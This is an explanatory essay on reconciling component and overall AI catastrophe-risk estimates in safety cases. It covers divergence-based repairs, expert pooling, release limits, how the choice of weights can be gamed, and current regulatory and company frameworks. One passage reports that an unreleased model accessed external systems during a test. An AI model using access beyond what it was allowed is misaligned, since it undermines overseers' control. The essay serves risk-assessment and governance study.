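Squared distance causes this problem because it treats a change from 1% to 2% like a change from 50% to 51%. The main alternative is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure from information theory that depends on ratios. *Aggregating incoherent agents who disagree* (Pettigrew, 2018) compares the two. Both are Bregman divergences, which correspond to proper scoring rules, so the accuracy guarantee applies to both.

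The reviewer's case has a simple solution under the unnormalised version of the divergence, which doesn't require the figures to add up to 100%. Let $q_i$ be the original pathway estimates, $S$ their sum and $T$ the direct estimate of the total. The repaired pathways are $x_i$, and their sum is the repaired total $t$. We want to minimise

$$\sum_i \left( x_i \ln\frac{x_i}{q_i} - x_i + q_i \right) + t \ln\frac{t}{T} - t + T$$

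Raising any $x_i$ raises $t$ by the same amount, so setting the derivative to zero gives

$$\ln\frac{x_i}{q_i} + \ln\frac{t}{T} = 0, \quad\text{or}\quad x_i = q_i\,\frac{T}{t}$$

Adding up the pathways then gives $t = S\,T/t$, so

$$t = \sqrt{S\,T}$$

The repaired total is the geometric mean of the direct estimate and the sum of the pathway estimates. If these are 10% and 6%, the total becomes 7.7% and the pathways become 2.6%, 3.9% and 1.3%. If the direct estimate is 1% instead, the total becomes 2.4% and the pathways become 0.8%, 1.2% and 0.4%. Every pathway estimate is multiplied by the same positive factor, so none can turn negative.

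| Distance | Total from 10% and 6% | Total from 1% and 6% | Accident risk in the 1% case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squared, equal weights | 9% | 2.25% | −0.25% |
| Kullback-Leibler, repaired to original | 7.7% | 2.4% | 0.4% |
| Kullback-Leibler, original to repaired | 8% | 3.5% | 0.6% |

The last two rows differ because the divergence from one set of estimates to another isn't the same as the divergence back. Measuring from the original estimates to the repaired ones leads to the arithmetic mean. Pettigrew favours measuring from the repaired estimates to the original ones, because only that direction guarantees that the repaired set is more accurate whatever happens. This is a good reason to prefer 2.4% to 3.5%, but the guarantee applies to the set as a whole and doesn't show that 2.4% is closer to the true risk.

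The geometric mean has another advantage over equal-weight least squares. It depends only on $S$ and $T$, so a developer can't change the total by splitting three pathways into thirty. But it still requires a judgment about weights. A direct estimate of 10% and components that sum to 6% give 8.8% if the direct estimate gets three times the weight of the components, and 6.8% if the weights are reversed.

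Ratios also make the result very sensitive to tiny numbers. If the reviewer writes "one in a million" for the total while the pathways add up to 6%, the repaired total is about 0.024%, and every pathway shrinks by a factor of about 245. If the reviewer chose "one in a million" only because it sounded small enough, the repair would discard most of the information in the pathway estimates. With large probabilities, the formula can also give a total above 100%. For example, components that add up to 150% and a stated total of 90% give 116%.

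Hess and Levine discuss a binary version of the divergence that avoids impossible values by also comparing the probabilities that each event doesn't happen. It gives 7.8% and 2.4% for the reviewer's two cases, so the choice of version hardly matters when the risks are small.

If the pathways can overlap, the nearest coherent set may imply something that nobody believes. Suppose a reviewer gives 2% for misuse, 3% for loss of control, 1% for a third pathway and 1% for the total. The total only has to be at least as large as each pathway, so least squares raises it to 2%, lowers loss of control to 2% and leaves misuse at 2%. Because these three figures are equal, every catastrophe would have to involve both misuse and loss of control. The Kullback-Leibler repair sets all three to 1.8%, which has the same implication. The reviewer never suggested such a link, so the analyst should ask about the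 overlap before accepting either answer.

### Measuring how incoherent a set of beliefs is

Hess and Levine define incoherence as the distance to the nearest coherent set, so repairing a set of estimates also measures how bad the problem was. With the unnormalised divergence, the reviewer's incoherence is

$$\left(\sqrt{T} - \sqrt{S}\right)^2$$

This comes to 0.005 if the direct estimate is 10% and 0.021 if it is 1%. The gaps are similar, at four and five percentage points, but the second case is about four times as incoherent. The same formula gives 0.0068 for the expert whose total was 33 times the sum of the parts and 0.0046 for the one who was off by a factor of 1.2, reversing the order that squared distance produced.

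For the two forecasters whose estimates for an event and its negation had a sum ten points away from 100%, the binary version gives about the same scores as the betting approach. Paleka and colleagues derived the betting scores from a trader's guaranteed profit.

A weakness of these measures is that restating a belief can change the result. Hess and Levine give the example of a meteorologist who says there is a 40% chance of rain and a 70% chance of clouds. Anyone can infer a 30% chance of sun, so it shouldn't matter whether the meteorologist says so. But equal-weight least squares counts every stated number. If the reviewer adds that there is a 90% chance of no catastrophe, the method returns a total of 9.4% instead of 9%, because it counts the same belief twice. Analysts can avoid this by choosing the questions in advance and removing restatements.

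Hess and Levine also describe a case in which there is a statistical reason to choose one direction of the divergence. If each expert's estimate is the share of successes in some number of independent trials, the most likely coherent probabilities are found by minimising the binary divergence from the original estimates to the repaired ones, with experts weighted by their number of trials. For experts who all judge a single event, this gives the arithmetic mean, while the opposite direction gives the geometric mean of the odds, which Froolow used. Estimates of catastrophic AI risk don't come from repeated trials, so this argument doesn't determine which direction to use for them.

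### Pooling several experts

As the example with three experts showed, averages of coherent experts' probabilities stay coherent, but medians and geometric means taken event by event may not. Geometric pooling usually fixes this by rescaling the results so that the probabilities of all possible outcomes add up to 100%.

The choice between the two kinds of average can matter more than the repair. Suppose two experts judge whether a monitoring system and a network block will fail during an attack, and both think the failures are independent.

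| | Monitoring fails | Block fails | Both fail | Block fails if monitoring does |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | 10% | 10% | 1% | 10% |
| Expert 2 | 50% | 50% | 25% | 50% |
| Arithmetic average | 30% | 30% | 13% | 43% |
| Geometric pool of the four possible outcomes | 25% | 25% | 6.3% | 25% |

The arithmetic average gives twice the risk that both safeguards fail as geometric pooling does. Pettigrew discusses two standard objections to the arithmetic average, and this example illustrates both. First, it treats the failures as related, although each expert considers them independent. Second, its result depends on whether new evidence arrives before or after averaging. If monitoring fails, the chance that the block also fails is 30% when the experts update before their probabilities are averaged, but 43% when the average itself is updated. Geometric pooling avoids both problems.

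But the arithmetic average gives the better answer if each expert is equally likely to be right. A monitoring failure is then evidence for the second expert, who thought it five times as likely, so the panel should worry more about the block. The 30% comes from keeping the two experts' weights equal after the second has made the better prediction.

Pettigrew argues that if the experts are coherent and an analyst uses anything other than an arithmetic average, there is some other forecast that every expert expects to be more accurate. Geometric pooling also makes the panel's probability zero if even one expert answers zero. Several participants in the persuasion tournament answered exactly zero on each question, so this problem rules out geometric pooling for catastrophes unless the analyst removes or changes those answers.

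### Repair first or pool first?

When experts disagree and their probabilities are incoherent, an analyst can make each expert's probabilities coherent and then pool them, or pool them first and make the result coherent. Pettigrew illustrates the choice with two influenza experts who estimate the probability that the next pandemic will occur in 2019. Amira gives 50% that it will and 10% that it won't, while Benito gives 20% and 60%.

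The squared-distance repair adds the same amount to both of an expert's figures, so Amira's become 70% and 30%, and Benito's 30% and 70%. The Kullback-Leibler repair multiplies both by the same factor, which gives Amira 83% and 17%, and Benito 25% and 75%. If Amira has 40% of the weight and Benito 60%, the panel's probability of a pandemic in 2019 is as follows:

| Repair and pooling method | Repair first | Pool first |
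|---|---|---|
| Squared distance, arithmetic average | 46.0% | 46.0% |
| Kullback-Leibler, arithmetic average | 48.3% | 44.4% |
| Squared distance, geometric pool | 45.8% | 49.6% |
| Kullback-Leibler, geometric pool | 49.6% | 49.6% |

The order of repairing and pooling makes no difference if the analyst uses squared distance with arithmetic averaging, or Kullback-Leibler divergence with geometric pooling. The analyst can also do both in one step by finding the coherent set of probabilities with the smallest weighted average distance to all the experts' estimates. This also gives 46.0% with squared distance and 49.6% with Kullback-Leibler divergence, provided the analyst measures the divergence from the coherent set to the experts' estimates. Pettigrew proves that within the Bregman family, squared distance is the only measure that fits arithmetic averaging in this way, and Kullback-Leibler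 divergence is the only one that fits geometric pooling.

These results concern outcomes that exclude one another and cover every possibility. An AI risk estimate usually includes a total as well as its parts, and in that case even the Kullback-Leibler divergence and geometric pooling can conflict. In Pettigrew's example, two coherent experts estimate the probability of a pandemic in 2019, in 2020, in neither year, and in either year.

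| | 2019 | 2020 | Neither | Either |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carmen | 20% | 30% | 50% | 50% |
| Donal | 60% | 30% | 10% | 90% |

Pooling the first three columns geometrically and adding up gives 74.3% for "either", while finding the coherent set of probabilities nearest to all eight estimates gives 72.8%. With arithmetic averaging and squared distance, both methods give 70%, and Pettigrew takes this agreement as a reason to prefer that combination.

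For small risks, though, repairing by squared distance can produce negative probabilities, and replacing them with zero makes the order of repairing and pooling matter again. Combining the Kullback-Leibler repair with an arithmetic average avoids both negative probabilities and the veto, but the result still depends on which step comes first. Suppose two reviewers each give pathway estimates that add up to 6%, but one puts the total at 10% and the other at 1%. Repairing first gives an average total of 5.1%, and pooling first gives 5.7%.

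Pettigrew doubts that there is a general reason to prefer repairing before pooling or the reverse, though he allows that the cause of the incoherence might provide one. In a safety case, repairing first has a practical advantage, because pooling can hide mistakes. If one reviewer's pathways add up to 6% but their stated total is 10%, and another's add up to 10% but their stated total is 6%, both averages are 8%. The pooled figures look coherent, so nobody has a reason to ask either reviewer which figure they meant.

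## Would reconciled numbers make an AI safety case more trustworthy?

A reconciled total gives decision-makers one figure to compare with a risk limit, but it can't be better than the estimates and weights used to produce it. The work of reconciling may be more valuable than the total, because reviewers who have to state a residual, say how sure they are of each estimate and explain any mismatch will probably catch mistakes they would miss if they gave only a single overall rating.

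### An illustrative procedure

The illustrative procedure below combines methods from safety engineering, expert elicitation and forecasting. It is not an established practice, and nobody has tested the whole sequence.

1. The developer defines the event (at least 1,000 deaths), the system (one model with its safeguards running) and the period (one year). It also sets the risk limit and adopts a rule that assigns each catastrophe to one pathway.
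2. A reviewer estimates the total before seeing any list of pathways, because a list can lower people's estimates of whatever is missing from it. In a later session, the reviewer estimates each pathway in the same answer format.
3. The reviewer estimates the residual, the risk from routes that aren't on the list.
4. The reviewer says how uncertain each estimate is and whether the errors are likely to go in the same direction. These answers determine the weights.
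5. The developer compares the total with the sum of the parts and investigates any large gap.
6. The developer reconciles whatever gap remains.
7. The developer publishes the estimates from before and after reconciliation, with the weights and the reasons for every change.

The reviewer in the running example gave 2% for misuse, 3% for loss of control, 1% for an accident and 10% for the total. Suppose the reviewer adds a residual of 2%, so the parts sum to 8%, and considers the errors independent.

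| | Before | Standard deviation | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 2% | 1 point | 2.1% |
| Loss of control | 3% | 1 point | 3.1% |
| Accident | 1% | 1 point | 1.1% |
| Unlisted routes | 2% | 3 points | 2.6% |
| Total | 10% | 4 points | 8.9% |

The variances are 16 for the total, 9 for the residual and 1 for each of the three named pathways, which add up to 28. The total therefore falls by 16/28 of the two-point gap, and the residual rises by 9/28. The estimates for the named pathways hardly change, because the reviewer was fairly sure of them.

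On these assumptions, the reconciled total has a standard deviation of about 2.6 points, compared with 4 for the direct judgment and 3.5 for the sum of the parts. But this improvement depends on the errors being independent, which is doubtful when one person made all the estimates.

Hu and Kang describe any reconciliation by the source of the constraint, the output that must meet it, and the rule for choosing one of the many answers that would work. If a developer publishes all three with its reconciled estimates, readers can redo the calculation with a different rule.

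### The weights can decide a release

Suppose the developer may release the model only if the risk is below 8%. This limit is invented, and it is eighty times the 0.1% that Clymer and colleagues give as an example. The table applies the limit to several repairs of the reviewer's original estimates, which did not yet include a residual.

| Repair | Total | Below 8%? |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 9% | No |
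| Variance of the total three times that of each pathway | 8% | No, exactly at the limit |
| Kullback-Leibler divergence, repaired to original | 7.7% | Yes |
| Variance proportional to the estimate | 7.5% | Yes |
| Standard deviation of 4 points for the total, 1 for each pathway | 6.6% | Yes |

The reviewer's beliefs and the model are the same in every row. To get a total below 8%, the developer only has to argue that the standard deviation of the direct judgment is more than 1.73 times that of each pathway. That is easy to argue, and nobody has a record of past errors that could refute it.

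Adding the 2% residual changes the decision more than any of these weights. With it, the parts sum to 8%. The direct judgment is 10%, so every weighted compromise with independent errors lies between 8% and 10%, and none passes. However, the residual is the easiest figure to argue down. If the reviewer had put it at 0.5%, with the same standard deviations, the reconciled total would be exactly 8%. If the reviewer had also claimed to know the residual as precisely as the named pathways, the total would be 7.2%.

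The developer can avoid having to choose weights by releasing the model only if both the direct judgment and the sum of the parts, including the residual, are below the limit. Weights matter only when the limit lies between the two estimates, and in that case the estimates don't settle whether the risk is below the limit. However, one careless answer can block a safe model, so the rule needs to include a way to challenge an estimate.

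### Who should set the weights?

The developer usually knows the most about the system, but it benefits from releasing it. It could lower the reconciled estimate by choosing the weights or the distance measure, by splitting or merging pathways, or by picking reviewers whose direct judgments of risk tend to be low. Some of this could happen without bad intent, since people tend to look harder for mistakes in results they dislike.

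Fixing the weights before anyone gives an estimate would prevent a developer from adjusting them to fit the estimates. But a developer that already knew its reviewers' direct judgments tended to be higher than the sums of their component estimates could still choose favourable weights in advance. An outside body could make this harder by setting the same weights for every developer, but it would have no better evidence about the right values. Publishing the total under several sets of weights therefore seems safer than trusting anyone to choose one.

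Touzet and colleagues describe a division of labour that would suit reconciled risk estimates. Developers model the risk, independent experts audit the model, and regulators compare the result with tolerance thresholds set in advance. They leave the thresholds to policymakers, because how much risk a society should accept isn't a technical question.

An auditor can also find errors that no coherence test or reconciliation algorithm would reveal. When METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February report, it found that Anthropic's summary of a staff survey had counted a missing response as negative. METR also recommended a larger sample and more detailed answer options.

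### Should a high estimate ever come down?

In the running example, reconciliation raises the estimate for every pathway because the direct judgment of overall risk is higher than the sum of the pathway estimates. If the reviewer's direct judgment had been 1%, the repairs in the release table would have lowered the estimate for loss of control from 3% to between about 0.9% and 2.7%.

One argument for such cuts is statistical. Suppose a developer assesses ten pathways, each with a true risk of 1%, and its estimates have random errors with a standard deviation of half a percentage point. The highest estimate will be about 1.8% on average. A developer that always accepted the highest estimate without adjusting it would spend much of its effort on pathways that looked dangerous only by chance.

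But some high estimates reflect evidence rather than random error. If the 3% reflects a specific flaw that a security team found in the monitoring system, it shouldn't be lowered because someone who hasn't heard about the flaw is vaguely optimistic. Reconciliation can distinguish these cases only through its weights, and a reviewer who sets the weights in advance can't know who will discover what.

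One could reply that caution should be built into the limit rather than the estimates. If the developer has already set a low limit because catastrophes are so terrible, also refusing to lower any high estimate counts the same caution twice. This objection is good when the errors are well understood, as in insurance. For AI, a sensible compromise would be to use the reconciled figures to divide up a research budget and the original figures to test each pathway against its own limit. Lowering a pathway's estimate would then require a reason that concerns the pathway itself.

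### Investigating a mismatch or smoothing it

A gap can have several causes, and most need different corrections. The table shows what the reviewer might find when investigating the gap between 10% and 8%.

| Explanation | Correction | Total |
|---|---|---|
| The direct judgment included disasters with fewer than 1,000 deaths | Lower the direct judgment | 8% |
| The direct judgment included a pathway that the reviewer forgot to list, with a 2% risk | Add the pathway | 10% |
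| The estimates for the parts covered only the first nine months | Extend them to a year | About 10.5% |
| The answers differ only through random error | Reconcile | 8.9% |

Reconciling the estimates is the right response only for the case in the last row. In the other cases, it would replace a mistake that someone could have found with a smaller one that nobody will look for. This is the main argument for investigating a large mismatch.

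Investigating a gap between the estimates takes up experts' scarce time, and a reviewer who has to explain the gap may change whichever number is easiest to change. The estimates would then be coherent even though nobody had learned anything.

Developers may also investigate selectively. Suppose the true risk is 9%, the limit is 8%, and each assessment has a random error with a standard deviation of 2 points. A single assessment falls below the limit 31% of the time. If the developer repeats the assessment whenever the result is too high, its chance of passing rises to 52% with two attempts and 67% with three.

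The developer should therefore decide in advance which gaps to investigate, regardless of whether they help or hurt the case for release. The stated uncertainties aren't much use for deciding this, because they are so wide that almost any mismatch can be attributed to them. In the procedure above, the gap between the total and the sum of the parts has a standard deviation of 5.3 percentage points, so even a total of 1% against parts that sum to 8% would be only 1.3 standard deviations from agreement.

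A better trigger would be any logical contradiction, such as a total risk estimate lower than the estimate for one of its pathways, or any gap larger than a factor of two. The factor is arbitrary, but a developer that publishes it can't quietly ignore a larger gap. By this standard, the reviewer's 10% and 8% are close enough to reconcile, but 1% and 8% are not.

### What current rules ask for

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI gives developers a voluntary way to comply with parts of the AI Act. The code's text in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* commits signatories to estimating the probability and severity of harm for each systemic risk (roughly, the large-scale risks of the most advanced models). The estimates don't have to be numbers. A signatory may use a label such as "moderate", a pair such as "unlikely" and "high impact", or percentage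 ranges with ranges of damage in euros.

Signatories must then determine whether each risk and the overall risk are acceptable, and may proceed only if all of them are. The code sets no numerical limit. Signatories are asked to describe how they reach both judgments, but the code doesn't specify how the overall judgment should follow from the separate ones. Under the code, a developer could therefore use something like the illustrative procedure, or rate the overall risk by intuition and explain why.

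CSET, a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, points out that developers choose their own acceptable level of risk, but have to set it in advance so that they can't relax it before a release. The code doesn't mention weights for combining estimates, and a developer could use these weights to get round a fixed limit.

The code also requires a safety margin that allows for errors in the assessment, taking into account the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". If the developer in the running example set a margin of one standard deviation, the reconciled total would have to be about 5.4% or lower to meet an 8% limit. The reviewer's 8.9% is well above that, and so are all the repaired totals in the earlier table, so the choice between those weights would not have changed the result.

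Companies' own frameworks are similar. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires the company to assess the remaining risk for each threat model, make an overall assessment, and explain whether the benefits justify the risks. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* describes estimating severity and probability for cyberattacks, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, but OpenAI hasn't yet developed a comparable approach for harmful manipulation. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* separates inherent risk, before mitigation, from residual risk, which here means the risk left after mitigation, not the risk from unlisted pathways.

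| Developer | Standard for going ahead | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Benefits justify the identified risks | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| OpenAI | Remaining risk is within acceptable levels | Company leadership, advised by a safety group |
| Google DeepMind | The company determines that the remaining risk is acceptable | A corporate governance body |

The entries on who decides at OpenAI and Google DeepMind come from OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* and a Google DeepMind (2025) announcement. Both companies may have changed their procedures since. In August 2026, OpenAI was preparing a new version of its framework, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

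These standards rest on what models can do and on judgments of acceptability, so they include no percentage to compare with a reconciled total. OpenAI describes its decision on whether a model has reached a capability threshold as a "holistic judgment", though it leans towards caution and has treated models as past a threshold when it couldn't rule that out. Such judgments can take account of evidence that has no place in a formula, and a problem can be clear without a new estimate of total risk. For example, eWeek reports that OpenAI paused its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it strengthened safeguards, after an unreleased model accessed external systems during a test.

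A limit also matters only if the developer is bound by it. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's original policy required the company to pause if it couldn't put adequate mitigations in place in time. The current policy presents its strictest standards as recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic's stated reason is that it can't commit to them alone, because less careful developers might then set the pace. If Anthropic relies heavily on the argument that its models add little to the risk from other developers' models, its board and an independent trust must also approve the report. An 8% limit with a similar exception would need two numbers, one for the total risk and one for what the developer adds to it.

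### Are the estimates too unreliable to use?

Reconciling estimates is pointless if they contain no information. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay in their newsletter AI as Normal Technology, the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that forecasts of human extinction from AI are little more than guesses.

They consider three ways to justify a probability. An insurer can use past accidents among similar drivers, but extinction from AI resembles nothing in the historical record. Astronomers can combine thousands of observed small asteroid impacts with physics to estimate the frequency of large ones, but there is no comparable theory of how AI and society will develop. The remaining way is personal judgment, which varied widely in the persuasion tournament. A quarter of the AI experts put the risk of extinction from AI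 at 12% or more, while a quarter of the superforecasters put it near zero. Averaging the forecasts doesn't remove a bias that most forecasters share.

Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that a good track record on other questions helps. They imagine one forecaster who knows the true probability of every event, and another who gives the same forecasts but never goes below 1%. They calculate that telling the two apart would take around a hundred million forecasts with the logarithmic score, and a trillion with the Brier score.

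Those figures assume the forecasters judge different events, with probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%. If both forecasters judged the same events, all with true probabilities below 1%, roughly a thousand events would be enough under the logarithmic score. Scoring could therefore, in principle, detect people who exaggerate rare risks. But nobody has a thousand resolved questions that resemble an AI catastrophe, so this correction doesn't make the long-run forecasts more trustworthy.

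The objection is weaker for some components. A developer can measure how often its monitoring catches staged attacks, and Narayanan and Kapoor themselves support forecasts of AI capabilities and economic effects. A safety case could mark which inputs are measured and which are judgments. In the running example, the residual and the direct total would be pure judgment, and they also have the largest error bars.

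Narayanan and Kapoor limit their claim to public policy and accept that forecasts may help companies make private decisions. They argue that governments shouldn't restrict people's freedom on the basis of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject, so those who want restrictions have to justify their numbers. A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer. If nobody can estimate the risk reliably, the developer can't show that it is below the limit, which is a reason not to release the model. People who disagree about whether to use such numbers often disagree about who should bear the burden of proof.

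One reader of the essay commented that if forecasts are too poor to support restrictions, they are also too poor to support the essay's claim that restrictions would probably increase the risk. Another objected that policymakers can't tell from a probability of doom what difference an intervention would make. The same objection applies to release decisions. If the model would carry a 7% risk even when only the developer's staff used it, and an 8.9% risk once released, releasing it would add 1.9 percentage points, and keeping it private would leave most of the risk in place.

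Coherent numbers can also all be wrong. If all the reviewer's figures were a tenth of what they should be, the total would still match its parts as well as before. Reconciliation might do harm if readers took agreement between the figures as evidence that they were correct. Narayanan and Kapoor warn that people tend to treat quantified estimates as more valid than verbal ones, although different people interpret the same number very differently. They mention that Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, called herself a techno-optimist because she put the probability of doom at only 15%.

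Checking that component and overall risk estimates agree can reveal errors, but it isn't meant to prove that the estimates are accurate. Accountants likewise check that columns add up because a mismatch reveals an error, even though dishonest books can also add up. The check takes little effort, and it works best if the developer also publishes the original estimates, so that readers can see how much of the agreement came from reconciling them.

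### Ranges instead of single numbers

If reviewers can't defend 3% as opposed to 2% or 4%, they could give a range. In the theory of imprecise probability, which the statistician Peter Walley set out in a 1991 book, a lower and an upper bound replace each single probability. The bounds contradict one another only if no probability distribution fits inside all of them. Suppose the reviewer gives these ranges:

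| | Lower bound | Upper bound |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse | 1% | 4% |
| Loss of control | 1% | 6% |
| Accident | 0.5% | 2% |
| Unlisted routes | 0.5% | 5% |
| Sum of the parts | 3% | 17% |
| Total, judged directly | 5% | 15% |

The component estimates allow any total from 3% to 17%. The direct judgment of 5% to 15% falls within that range, so nobody has to choose weights to reconcile them. But a direct judgment of 0.5% to 2% would contradict the component estimates, which sum to at least 3%, and the reviewer would have to reconsider at least one of the estimates.

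However, the range from 5% to 15% includes the 8% limit, so the developer can't use the range alone to decide whether to release the model. A cautious developer could require the upper bound to be below the limit. But that rule penalises reviewers who admit how little they know, and gives the developer a reason to prefer those who offer narrow ranges. Reviewers who can't justify a single estimate may also struggle to justify the upper and lower bounds of a range.

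These bounds differ from the error bars in the illustrative procedure. A reviewer who thinks the risk is equally likely to be 5% or 15% can average the two to get an overall probability of 10% and compare that with the limit. A reviewer with an imprecise probability declines to say how likely each value in the range is, so there is no average to compare.

Adding the ends of the ranges is correct for hard bounds but not for 90% ranges, for the reason Hu and Kang give about quantiles. If errors follow a bell curve with the procedure's standard deviations, the 90% ranges are about 1.6 points either way for each named pathway and 4.9 for the residual. Adding these gives 9.9 points either way for the sum, but the correct figure for independent errors is 5.7. A developer that added the ends might therefore miss a real mismatch.

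### Evidence for, evidence against, and ignorance

*Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) proposes measures of uncertainty that separate ignorance from randomness. For example, suppose a die has a star on one side, two blank sides and three hidden sides. Belief, the degree to which the known sides support rolling a star, is 1/6. Plausibility is 4/6, because only the two blank sides rule a star out. Someone who had to give a probability might say 1/3, because one of the three visible sides has a star.

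For AI risk, Lohn suggests asking experts two additional questions: how strong the evidence for a catastrophe is, and how strong the evidence against it is. The answers give three numbers that add up to one, for evidence in favour, evidence against and ignorance. Lohn converts them to a probability by dividing the evidence in favour by all the evidence:

$$p = \frac{C}{C + N}$$

where $C$ is the evidence for a catastrophe and $N$ the evidence against it. An expert who says 25% could therefore mean 0.25 for and 0.75 against, with no ignorance, or 0.001 for and 0.003 against, with 0.996 ignorance. A policymaker would want to know which. The conversion is debatable, though. If the second expert instead split the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, the probability would be about 50%.

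Lohn considers only whether a catastrophe happens, but the underlying mathematics, called Dempster-Shafer theory, also covers several pathways. Unlike probability theory, it allows the total to exceed the sum of its parts even when the list of pathways is complete. This is because evidence can support "some catastrophe" without supporting any particular pathway, as a general history of accidents with new technology might. The reviewer could then have a Belief of 10% in a catastrophe and Beliefs of 2%, 3% and 1% in the three pathways, with the other four points assigned to the list as a whole. This may be what some people mean when they give a total that exceeds its parts. A total of 1% would still be impossible, because evidence for loss of control is also evidence for a catastrophe.

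Combining experts' estimates is less satisfactory. Lohn takes two experts who are 15% and 20% confident in a catastrophe and shows that the combined estimate depends on how the analyst interprets the remaining 85% and 80%, and on which rule the analyst uses to combine them.

| Meaning of the remaining 85% and 80% | Rule | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | Dempster's or Yager's | 32% | 100% |
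| Evidence against a catastrophe | Dempster's | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| Evidence against a catastrophe | Yager's | 3% | 32% |

Yager's rule counts conflict between the experts as ignorance, while Dempster's rule discards the conflict and rescales the rest. Both assume the experts have independent evidence. For experts who have read the same material, Lohn recommends logarithmic pooling, which gives about 17% if neither expert admits any ignorance. A developer could tune a result by choosing among these rules at least as easily as by choosing reconciliation weights.

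Lohn acknowledges that the rules can produce strange and varied answers, and that experts may be less accurate with Belief and Plausibility because they have more practice with probabilities. He recommends the measures mainly for thinking and communicating more clearly. For that purpose, his two questions would fit easily into the illustrative procedure, next to the request for a residual. The developer would still need a decision rule, because an 8% limit falls between a Belief of 3% and a Plausibility of 32%, just as it falls within a range from 5% to 15%.
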